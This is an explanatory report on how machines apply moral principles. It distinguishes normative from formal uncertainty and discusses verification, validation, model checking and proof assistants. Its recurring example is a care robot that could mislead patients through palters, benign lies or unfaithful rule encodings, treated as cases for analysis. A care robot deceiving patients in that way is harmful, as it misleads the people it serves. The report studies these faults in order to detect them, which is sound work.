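# Formal and normative uncertainty: how a machine can check whether it has applied a moral principle correctly

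## What can a machine get wrong when it follows a moral principle?

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines, some of them working programs and others designs detailed enough to build from. The moral principle that such a machine acts on may be mistaken, or the principle may be sound but the formula and program that stand for it may fail to capture it.

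Philosophers call doubt about the principle moral or normative uncertainty. Doubt about the formula and the program has no single name. This report calls it "formal uncertainty", which is not an established term in this sense. Relevant literature can be found under verification, validation, faithfulness or interpretation.

### Five places where a care robot can fail

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot for a rehabilitation centre. The robot reminds diabetic patients about their diet, counts their exercise repetitions through a camera and calls staff when a patient may be at risk. Suppose the centre gives a robot like this one another instruction: do not deceive patients.

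Several steps separate that sentence from anything the robot does. Someone chooses the principle. Someone turns it into an encoding, the formula, rule set or other formal statement that stands for the principle inside the machine. A programmer writes code to compute the encoding. When the robot is about to act, the code needs a case description, which states the act and its circumstances in terms the encoding can use. The case description depends on facts that come from sensors, records and people. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others are correct.

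A machine may follow a principle that is itself wrong, such as a ban on all deception, since some deception may be kind. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, describe a patient on a dementia ward who was calling out for "mam". A healthcare assistant replied that she was at home and fine, and the patient did not ask again. When a patient asks after a relative who has died, the truth can cause major distress. Kant would still forbid the lie. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* contrasts his position with the utilitarian one, on which a lie can be right if it serves the interests of the person who hears it. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, describes the same dispute about robots, citing critics who think the intention to deceive is unethical however good the motive, and others who accept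 benign deception that leaves the patient better off. Tamir's own proposal allows "minimally-necessary deception". If the critics are wrong, a robot that always obeys an instruction not to deceive will hurt some patients, and nobody will find the fault by reading its code.

Even when the principle is right, the rule written to implement it can be wrong. Software can't act on the word "deceive" alone, so an engineer writes the rule "never assert what you believe to be false". That roughly bans lying, which is not the same as deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief, which a person can do by saying something true or by saying nothing. In one of the entry's examples, Mary's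 boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She answers, truthfully, that her ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that they went on a date the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and the engineer's rule would allow the robot to do it too. If a patient asked whether the doctor had looked at her scan, the robot could truthfully reply that the doctor had been in surgery all morning, even though the doctor had read the scan the night before.

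The rule also permits the robot to stay silent while a patient draws the wrong conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper on the study of what goes on inside AI models, adds that people deceive by their actions, as with a feint in sport. Tamir worries that a lifelike face may lead patients to think the robot can return their affection, and the rule does not cover this because a face asserts nothing. The word "believe" creates another gap, because in a program it has to stand for something that code can look up, such as a record that the statement is false. If there is no record either way, the rule permits the robot to tell a patient that the nurse is on her way. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception would cover this bluff if the claim turned out to be false, because the deceiver need only lack belief in the claim, rather than believe it is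 false. The rule can also be too strict, since it would stop the robot from reading a novel to a patient if the programmer counted every spoken sentence as an assertion.

Specialists make the same mistake, writing a formula that is good logic but captures a different idea from the one they intended. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews attempts to define dishonesty in logical symbols. The computer scientist Chiaki Sakama first offered one formula as a definition of deception, then later used it unchanged to define a half-truth, presumably because Sakama had seen its shortcomings.

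An engineer can get the encoding right and still end up with a program that computes something else. De Sanctis and colleagues write their robot's rules in the form "if this, then do that, unless...", with the exceptions in a fixed order and the last one that applies taking priority. One of the rules covers a patient who has stopped exercising. By default the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The exceptions then run as follows:

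- if the patient did too few repetitions, encourage the patient;
- if the patient has already had encouragement, ask for input through a screen;
- if the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

If a patient has done too few repetitions, has already been encouraged and is now in pain, every exception applies and the robot should alert the nurse. But programmers often write code that stops at the first condition that fits. Here, that code would make the robot urge the patient to carry on, even though the written rule is correct.

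A machine with a good rule and a good program can still go wrong if the case description is incomplete. Murray and colleagues report that a nurse gave a patient paracetamol with the words "Here's a little drink for you". Suppose a robot does the same, and the case description states only that the robot offers the patient a drink and calls it a drink. That description is true, but even an excellent encoding of "do not deceive" would not forbid the act, because the description omits that the cup holds medicine and that the patient might refuse it if she knew.

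Last, the robot may have its facts wrong. It tells a patient that her daughter is coming at three because the visit is on the calendar, but the daughter has cancelled by phone. The calendar needs correcting whether or not the robot's statement counts as deception, which philosophers disagree about. Some think a person can deceive by honest mistake, while many others use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for the rest.

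### Normative, formal and empirical uncertainty

The people responsible for the robot rarely know in advance which of these faults it has, so each fault has a matching kind of uncertainty. Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, and it remains even when all the relevant facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues call this moral uncertainty and use "normative uncertainty" for a wider class that includes uncertainty about theories of rational choice and of knowledge. Only the moral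 kind matters for the care robot. Its owners are in Alice's position if they can predict exactly how a patient will react to the truth and to a lie, but can't say which the robot ought to tell her.

Empirical uncertainty is doubt about the non-moral facts of a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a standard example. Jill, a doctor, is treating a minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not fully cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She has no doubt about her values, and one more fact about the drugs would settle her choice. Without that fact, she should prescribe A, even though she can be certain it is not the best drug.

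Formal uncertainty is doubt about whether a formula or program faithfully captures the principle it stands for. The error may be in the encoding, like the rule that lets palters through, or in the program, like the code that stops at the wrong exception. In both cases, the principle that governs the robot is not the one people agreed on, but the two errors need different checks. Verification means checking that a program does what its encoding prescribes, and validation means checking that the encoding prescribes what people wanted. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish them by asking whether we have implemented the system correctly and whether we have implemented the correct system. An encoding that passes validation is faithful, which means that it has the same meaning as the principle it came from. Faithfulness is easily lost, as Dennis and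 Fisher learned when their own smart home would not evacuate its occupants in a fire.

Some faults in an encoding are detectable without comparing it with the principle. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, list four that can affect any set of rules: missing rules, contradictory rules, circular dependencies between rules, and redundant rules. Suppose the robot has one rule to answer every question truthfully and another never to say anything distressing. The rules conflict when a widow asks where her husband is. Software can detect this conflict from the rules alone, but it can't detect the palter that way, because "never assert what you believe to be false" contains no contradiction or circularity and is still not what the centre meant. Dyoub and Lisi also observe that most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated only informally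 or not at all.

Doubt about a case description can be empirical, formal or normative, so it is best to sort each doubtful description by the cause of the doubt. If the description says the cup holds water when it holds paracetamol, the doubt is empirical. If no description could mention the medicine because the encoding has no term for "contains medicine", the doubt is formal. Doubt about which features of a case a description has to mention is normative. For example, two people who know everything about the cup may still disagree about whether the patient's likely refusal matters.

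### Formal languages and the tools that check them

A formal language is a fixed stock of symbols with exact rules for combining them and an exact meaning for each combination, so that a computer can work out what follows from what. The review of definitions of dishonesty contains a good specimen, a formula for withholding information. In slightly simplified notation it reads

¬C(i, j, ¬p) ∧ B(i, ¬p) ∧ I(i, B(j, p)),

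where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". With the robot as i and the patient as j, it describes a robot that does not tell the patient that p is false, believes that p is false, and intends the patient to believe p.

Deontic logic has symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) takes "obligatory", written OB, as basic and defines the others from it. An act is permitted if its omission is not obligatory (PE p = ¬OB ¬p), and forbidden if its omission is obligatory (IM p = OB ¬p). If d stands for "the robot deceives a patient", the centre's instruction is OB ¬d. Logicians usually explain OB through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. OB p is true in a world when p holds in every world that is acceptable relative to it. The best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, also assumes that nothing is ever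 both obligatory and forbidden. Choosing this system can therefore settle the moral question of whether duties ever clash, perhaps without anyone noticing. Many people think they sometimes do, and a designer who agrees needs another logic.

A countermodel is a fully described situation in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. One is enough to refute the argument. For example, a countermodel shows that OB ¬d doesn't imply that the robot never deceives. Suppose there are two worlds, the actual one, where the robot deceives a patient, and another where it doesn't, and only the honest world is acceptable from the standpoint of both. Then OB ¬d is true in the actual world even though the robot deceives there. This is the right result, because duties can be broken. Countermodels are just as useful against a bad encoding. The remark about the doctor in surgery is a countermodel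 to the claim that a robot never deceives if it never asserts what it believes false.

Model checking is an automatic search through all possible runs of a modelled system for one that breaks a stated property. For the exercise rule, the model would list the states that the robot and patient can be in and the moves between them, and the property might be that the robot alerts the nurse whenever all the exceptions apply. The search would find the run in which the robot encourages a patient in pain instead of alerting the nurse. It would find a palter only if someone had first written down a property that palters break. Many such properties concern time. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building verified ethical properties into the development of AI, describes recent work that adds temporal operators to deontic logic to express what a system must do over a whole course of behaviour.

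A proof assistant is software, such as Isabelle or Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. It can handle general statements about every agent or every act, whereas a model checker searches the runs of one model. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for encoding deontic logics and ethical theories in Isabelle. Its larger case study is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but validation is needed to establish whether the formulas express what Gewirth meant.

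### Where the principle sits in different machines

All of this is easiest to apply to top-down systems, whose makers write an ethical theory into the machine, because people can read the encoding and tools can check it. The main danger is misreading the theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists may implement a faulty interpretation if they don't consult a philosopher.

Bottom-up systems learn from data, such as people's judgements about particular cases. A centre could have nurses label thousands of conversations as acceptable or not and train the robot's software on the labels. Nobody writes an encoding, so the robot follows whatever pattern the training produced. If the nurses never came across a palter, the labels don't cover palters, and nobody could spot the omission by reading the code. Dennis and Fisher think formal verification of purely bottom-up systems may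 not be possible yet, which leaves testing. Hybrid systems learn some of their inputs, such as how good or bad various outcomes are, and feed them into an explicit theory.

Developers of language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it, often write principles in ordinary English. They use these principles in training or include them in the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The centre could write only "do not deceive patients". A model that has learned how people use the word "deceive" might well avoid the remark about the surgery, which the engineer's formula allowed. But its reading of the word is spread across billions of numerical parameters, and people can judge that reading only by what the model writes or by studying its internals. A proof assistant can't use the English sentence until someone, possibly the model itself, translates it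 into logic, and the translation can go wrong in the same ways as the engineer's rule.

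## Is doubt about the encoding a different thing from doubt about morality?

The care centre may have to start using its robot before anyone has settled whether the principle is right or whether the encoding captures it. Philosophers have a well-developed theory of how to act when in doubt about moral principles. They did not develop it with encodings in mind, but we can use it to test whether doubt about an encoding is just a form of moral doubt.

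### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that weighs rival moral theories by how likely each is to be true. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an act, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of an act a is then

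EC(a) = C(T₁) × CW₁(a) + C(T₂) × CW₂(a) + ... + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a),

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of the act on that theory. The rule is to choose an act for which this sum is highest.

The philosopher Luca Zanetti illustrates the rule with three options and two theories that an agent finds equally likely. Option A scores 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, C scores the reverse, and B scores 80 on both. The expected choiceworthiness is 50 for A and C and 80 for B, so the agent should choose B, although it is not the best option on either theory. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, reasons the same way when she prescribes the safe one.

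A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely, but MacAskill and colleagues point out a weakness in it. Sophie has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so the rule permits the killing. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both forms permit the killing, but the rule now forbids it because the theory with credence 0.4 is the most likely. A machine could easily run into the same problem if two engineers encoded one principle in slightly different ways and the machine counted the results as two theories. The rule could then select a less likely principle that had only one encoding.

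The main argument for expected choiceworthiness is an analogy with empirical doubt, where the standard advice is to multiply values by probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral doubt differently. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for the bet. In another of their cases, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about the moral question of what makes something a person. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

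Zanetti is not convinced. Risk analysts often treat different kinds of uncertainty differently, and a person torn between moral theories should be able to tell how much of her doubt is moral.

The rule can also give unlikely theories too much influence. In another of Zanetti's cases, an agent has credence 0.495 in each of two theories that score option C at 100 and option A at 0. She has credence 0.01 in a third theory, which scores A at 9,999 and C at 0. The expected choiceworthiness of C is 99 and that of A is 99.99, so under the rule she should choose A, even though both theories she takes seriously favor C. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a machine, a few zeros added by mistake when encoding an unlikely theory could have the same effect.

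### Putting theories on one scale

The sum makes sense only if the scores are in the same unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can kill one person to save five, and who divides her credence equally between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. What she should do depends on whether a net loss of four lives is worse under utilitarianism than a killing is under the other theory, and neither theory contains the answer.

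Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare scores across moral theories. If two theories agree about the value of welfare and disagree only about whether beauty also matters, a unit of welfare can serve as the common measure, but this is little help in comparing utilitarianism with Kant's theory. Ted Lockhart proposes rescaling the scores so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on every theory. The scale then changes from one choice to the next, so a person can make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory she finds at all credible, than another series open to her. Equalising the variance of the scores over all possible options avoids that problem, but it requires a way of measuring an infinite set of options, and no way is obviously better than the others. Some theories don't produce scores at all. Kant's, for example, sorts acts into those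 that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it. For theories that only rank options, several philosophers suggest treating each theory as a voter and holding an election.

Zanetti observes that all these methods are mathematical models, and that doubt about which model to use is distinct from doubt about the moral theories. Anyone who builds a morally uncertain machine has to pick a model and program it, so this second doubt arises even within the standard theory of moral doubt. Zanetti suggests that an agent who distrusts the models could run several and choose an option that does reasonably well on most.

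### Harman's objection

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral uncertainty doesn't affect how they should act. In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, but it is poison. She is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs affected what a person should do in the same way, someone who acted on a false moral view they were certain of would be just as blameless. Harman thinks that a false moral view is no excuse, and concludes that moral beliefs don't affect what a person should do in the way factual beliefs do.

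Harman's main example is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to a speaker who thinks that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he now has a credence of 0.1 in that view. If the wrong is grave enough on the speaker's view, Bob must break his promise to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

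According to Actualism, Harman's alternative, what a person should do usually depends on the moral truth and the person's non-moral beliefs. Barbara, a police officer at a shooting range, thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot because she might kill someone, whatever she believes about the morality of killing.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person is excused if she did her best to find out what is right, by considering the facts and the arguments, and not merely because she was certain. Someone who did that and still failed has done all we can expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson has another objection, that it is fetishistic to care about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, instead of caring about the people and things that matter. He also sees a regress, since someone who is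 unsure which moral theory is true may be just as unsure which rule for handling moral doubt is correct, and so on without end. Trammell has shown that under fairly strong assumptions the rankings of the options converge as the regress goes on, so a person could be certain which option is best while still unsure of the rules.

Harman may be right about blame, but her view is less useful to the care centre, which can't install the moral truth in its robot without knowing what it is. Non-moral doubts still matter under Actualism, though. Whether a program computes its encoding is a non-moral question, like whether a bottle contains poison, so even someone who accepts Harman's argument has a reason to check the program.

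### Moral uncertainty in machines

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, name Bogosian (2017) and Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) among those who brought moral uncertainty into AI research. Ecoffet and Lehman applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In this line of work, a credence is often the share of people who support a moral theory, so the machine's choice is a compromise between groups.

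Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, put moral and empirical doubt into one formula. Their machine has a set of contexts, which are possible states of the facts, and a set of valuation functions, each representing a moral theory or outlook. For every combination of the two, the machine multiplies an act's score by the probability of that combination, then adds up the results. Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic image of a naked child in wartime. The system may not know who will see the post or whether the child's dignity matters more than the historical record. The formula accounts for both doubts, but not for the possibility that a valuation function misrepresents the theory it stands for.

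### How a doubtful encoding changes the verdict

That possibility is easy to add. Suppose that a theory Tᵢ has several candidate encodings, Eᵢ₁, Eᵢ₂ and so on, and that exactly one of them is faithful. The score of an act on that theory becomes an average over the candidates,

CWᵢ(a) = Pr(Eᵢ₁ is faithful) × Eᵢ₁(a) + Pr(Eᵢ₂ is faithful) × Eᵢ₂(a) + ...,

and this average goes into the formula for expected choiceworthiness in place of a single score.

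When the patient asks whether the doctor has looked at her scan, the robot could reply, truthfully but misleadingly, that the doctor has been in surgery all morning. The centre's owners have credence 0.6 in principle P, "calm worried patients, but never deceive them", and 0.4 in principle Q, "always tell patients what they ask about their own health". To rule out deception, the encoding of P relies on the rule against asserting what one believes to be false. Nothing in the remark is false, so it scores +10 on P. It scores −10 on Q. The alternative, calling a nurse, scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of the remark is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2, so the robot should make it.

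Now suppose that the engineers haven't noticed the problem with palters, but know from past projects that about one in five of their encodings is unfaithful. They therefore give the encoding of P a 0.8 probability of being right, and assume that if it is wrong, the remark really scores −10 on P. The average score on P falls from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The expected choiceworthiness of the remark is now 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−10) = −0.4, so the robot should call the nurse, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

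If the engineers test the encoding, find no fault and raise the probability that it is correct from 0.8 to 0.99, the average score on P rises to 9.8 and the expected choiceworthiness to +1.88. The verdict flips back once that probability passes about 0.83. A philosopher could also have flipped it by persuading the owners to raise their credence in P from 0.6 to just over 0.625, with the probability for the encoding still at 0.8. For the choice itself, then, MacAskill and colleagues seem to be right that the kind of doubt makes no difference.

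Doubt about whether P is true can be reduced by moral argument, such as objections to P and its implications in other cases, while doubt about the encoding can be reduced by test cases, countermodels and comparisons between independent translations. Someone who thinks P is false can check the encoding as well as anyone, just as an atheist can check a translation of the Bible. If the formula is bad, an engineer can rewrite it without changing the principle. Owners who confuse the two doubts may give up a sound principle because a poor encoding of it produced an appalling result.

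Testing can also count against the remark. If P forbids palters, the encoding is unfaithful, a good test would reveal this, and the remark would score −10 on both principles. A perfect test is still worth having in advance, because the robot could make the remark in the four cases out of five where it is worth +2 and call the nurse in the fifth, for an average of 1.6 instead of 0. No test of the encoding can raise the remark's value above +2, because the remaining doubt is about Q. The result also depends on the common scale. If a point on Q counted for more than one and a half points on P, the remark would be worse than calling the nurse even with a perfect encoding.

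The contrast is sharper on Harman's view. If P is the moral truth, the 0.6 and 0.4 drop out of the calculation but the 0.8 remains, and the remark is worth +6. If Q is the moral truth, the remark is worth −10.

A machine can go wrong when it uses one number to represent both doubt about the encoding and doubt about morality. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot, FROBO, in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, and so is any utilitarian score that depends on the forecast. Szabo and Modgil propose lowering the robot's credence in a theory only for the acts that it can't reliably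 evaluate with that theory.

In one of their examples, FROBO starts with credence 0.6 in a theory that always calculates consequences and 0.4 in one that follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. On the first theory, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. On the second, they score 4 and 3. The second theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room and needs no forecast, so for that room alone the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room ends up with 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room with about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. FROBO therefore chooses the right room, even though the left room scores one point higher on both theories.

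Szabo and Modgil accept this result. They compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

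Adjusting the scores for the unreliable forecast, as in the formula for doubtful encodings, is a less paradoxical way to handle FROBO. The credences can stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because a poor forecast is no evidence against utilitarianism and doesn't change how many people support it. FROBO might still go right, but only if at least one theory favoured the right room after the correction. FROBO's doubt is partly formal, because its program only approximates the utilitarian calculation, and partly empirical, because the end date of the blockade is uncertain, but no part of it is moral.

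### Where the two doubts run together

The scan example was simple because we assumed that P gave a definite verdict on the remark, which the encoding either captured or missed. People often accept a principle without knowing what it implies. Schechter, in *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, discusses whether parents should send a child to a public or a private school. The parents could know everything about the schools and the effect on public finances and still not know what they ought to do. Schechter thinks that even if they also knew the relevant general moral truths, they couldn't justifiably reach a verdict without first picking out the considerations that matter and weighing them against each other.

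Derivative moral uncertainty is doubt about the moral status of a particular act, and it can remain when a person has no doubt about fundamental principles. In a machine it is hard to separate from formal uncertainty. Engineers test an encoding by comparing its verdicts with the right ones. In an easy case, any competent speaker of the language can supply the right verdict. In a difficult case, someone has to work out the verdict by moral reasoning, and if hers differs from the machine's, either could be wrong.

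Schechter allows that a person can be justified in trusting a verdict without understanding the reasons for it, if its source has a good track record. The care centre could learn to trust its robot in this way. But people can only check a track record on cases where they know the answers, and most of those cases will be easy.

Deciding what information a machine receives is partly a moral choice. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, imagines a machine that applies the correct moral theory perfectly. If three factors, A, B and C, can matter morally but the machine can detect only A and B, it will wrongly treat situations that differ only in C as equivalent.

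Giving the machine more information can reduce its uncertainty, but Lundgren argues that doing so also creates moral problems. If a self-driving car had to detect whether a pedestrian was a grandmother, it might need facial recognition and a database of people's families, which would make every car part of a mass surveillance system. Extra inputs also take time to process and tend to make a system harder to understand. So somebody has to judge which inputs the machine needs, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and what is worth sacrificing to reduce it. Lundgren calls this the input-selection problem.

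The care robot has the same problem. To recognise that a patient would refuse her medicine if she knew it was in the cup, the robot might need her medical records and recordings of her conversations with staff. An encoding that ignores what the patient would refuse may be unfaithful to "do not deceive patients" and still be the right one to install, because the faithful one would require listening to patients all day. A check that measures only faithfulness will therefore miss other moral considerations.

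A principle can also be too vague to have a single faithful encoding. When the managers of the centre wrote "do not deceive patients", they may never have thought about palters. One encoding could forbid palters and another permit them, and both would fit what the managers had in mind. The 0.2 in the calculation is then not the probability of a mistranslation, because the principle has no definite meaning on this point. The managers have to make a moral decision about whether a robot may mislead patients with true statements.

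Thresholds raise the same difficulty, as Baum and Slavkovik's photograph example shows. They count one consideration for removing the picture and one against, and two for leaving it up and one against. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, leaving the picture up is the only permissible option. If one unfavourable consideration is enough to rule an option out, neither is permissible. An instruction to protect children and preserve history doesn't determine which threshold to use.

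In practice, a doubt is formal if the managers could settle it by explaining what they meant, and normative if they would have to make up their minds. Verification raises almost only formal doubts, since a program either computes its encoding or doesn't. Validation raises both kinds, so an engineer who resolves every vague point alone is making moral decisions for the centre, perhaps without realising it.

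### Can a proof reduce doubt about morality?

One might expect a proof assistant to reduce only formal doubt. Alan Gewirth's ethics is a good place to look for an exception, because Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from little more than the fact that someone acts. The argument, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), runs roughly as follows, from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
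2. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and some well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to interfere with them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has the same right.

The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth thought that any agent who rejects it contradicts herself.

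Kornai's *Bounding the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence* proposes using Gewirth's argument to guarantee that machines at least as autonomous and rational as people pose no threat to human existence. Kornai thinks that no physical lock or other safety mechanism could restrain such machines, so the guarantee has to be mathematical. If the argument is conclusive, a sufficiently rational machine with purposes of its own is committed to the principle. This bound would be one-sided, limiting the harm the machines could do without predicting how much good they might do.

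The proposal needs Gewirth's argument to be valid, which philosophers have long disputed. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle, and the software confirmed that its conclusion, that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being, follows from the encoded premises. To get this result, they had to write out assumptions that Gewirth had left implicit. Step 3 of the argument, which many critics reject, relies on the premise that, roughly, whatever an agent must regard as good in all circumstances ought to be the case. Isabelle can't establish whether that premise is true. A person might need something for everything she does and still not think that others have a duty to leave it alone.

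A reader's confidence in an argument's conclusion should be at least as high as the probability that its premises are all true and its reasoning is valid. Suppose she has a confidence of 0.7 in the premises and, independently, 0.8 in the reasoning. Her confidence in the conclusion should then be at least 0.56. A checked proof raises the 0.8 to almost 1 and the total to almost 0.7. This reduces her normative uncertainty, because she has better grounds for believing a moral principle, but further checking of the same proof won't take her past 0.7. She also has to ask whether the formulas express what Gewirth meant, a question that comes up again with formalisations of Kant. If she is 0.9 confident that they do, the proof supports Gewirth's own principle only to about 0.63.

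Formalising an argument can make a reader less confident in it. Suppose she gives each of four stated premises a probability of 0.95 and treats all the argument's premises as independent. The probability that all four are true is then about 0.81. If the formalisation uncovers three more premises that the argument needed all along, and she gives each of these 0.9, the probability that all seven are true is about 0.59. If she is certain that the conclusion is false, a valid proof should convince her that at least one premise is false.

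Kornai's guarantee also depends on two conditions that no proof about Gewirth's premises can establish. The machine has to be an agent in Gewirth's sense, acting for purposes it regards as good, and it isn't obvious that a chess program does that. It also has to act on the principles it is rationally committed to. People often see what consistency requires and do something else, and a machine might do the same. Kornai hopes to avert the worst consequences of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a high level of intelligence can serve any goal, good or bad.

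Even a machine that accepted the principle and always tried to obey it would have to work out what counts as interfering with someone's freedom. The care robot would need an encoding of "freedom" to decide whether a misleading remark about a scan counts as interference.

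## What does checking an ethical program prove, and what does it leave open?

An engineer who has encoded "freedom" or "deceive" can run a model checker on the program, but must first specify a property to check. The obvious one, that the machine always does the right thing, is hard to write down. Dennis and Fisher point to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about such cases, and small changes in the wording change their answers. Software can't confirm that a program produces the correct output if nobody can say what that output is.

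Dennis and Fisher therefore look for more modest properties to check. Some concern the mechanism, for example that the program always picks the option that is least bad according to its own theory. Others concern scenarios in which people agree on the answer, such as a house on fire.

### A robot that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a robot whose ethical reasoning runs in a separate layer of software that vets its actions. The robot shares a space with a person and some potentially dangerous objects. If the person seems likely to walk into danger, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept her, and a simulator predicts the outcome of each option. A program called the governor then ranks the options and picks one.

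The researchers used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as a trial code of ethics, despite their well-known shortcomings. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

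To check the governor, the researchers separated it from the planner and the simulator and gave it every possible set of comparisons between two or three tasks. Under each law, one task can be better than another, worse, or equally good. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 27 combinations for one law and 19,683 for all three. The model checker confirmed that whenever the governor chose a task that broke, for example, the third law, every alternative broke the first or the second. A few trial runs could not have established this, because they could have missed a combination where the governor chose wrongly.

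The result applies only to the governor. In a supplement to their study, Bremner and colleagues define the comparisons between tasks using three distances: from the person to danger, from the robot to its objective, and from the robot to danger. They argue that these comparisons can't form a cycle in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1. Such a cycle could leave no best task to choose. They assume that, for real distances, if x is closer to a danger than y, and y is closer than z, then x is closer than z.

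Distance from danger is also only a rough encoding of the first law. A robot could keep someone away from a hole in the floor by knocking her down, but this would injure her. The model checker can't detect this because the governor receives only the comparisons, which don't include injuries caused by the robot. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that, although they verified that the program follows the preferences they had chosen, they did not validate whether those preferences match what the people concerned value.

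The simulator can be wrong too. Dennis's workshop slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a conditional guarantee for a similar robot: if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes is in danger, that person doesn't fall into the hole. The researchers also used a second tool, PRISM, to calculate how likely a fall was. The model checker works on Java programs, but the physical robot used a Python library, so the proof applies to the robot only if the two versions behave alike.

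### An aircraft that has to land

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) deals with machines that must sometimes decide whether to obey a rule. Its example is an uncrewed aircraft with four principles, in descending order of importance: not harming people, not harming animals, not damaging itself and not damaging property.

The aircraft compares two plans by the principles that only one of them violates. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If the worst violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In one scenario from Dennis's slides, the aircraft is on the ground and chooses to turn left, which damages the aircraft and some airport hardware. The alternatives are to turn right, which damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, or to carry on, which risks hitting a manned aircraft.

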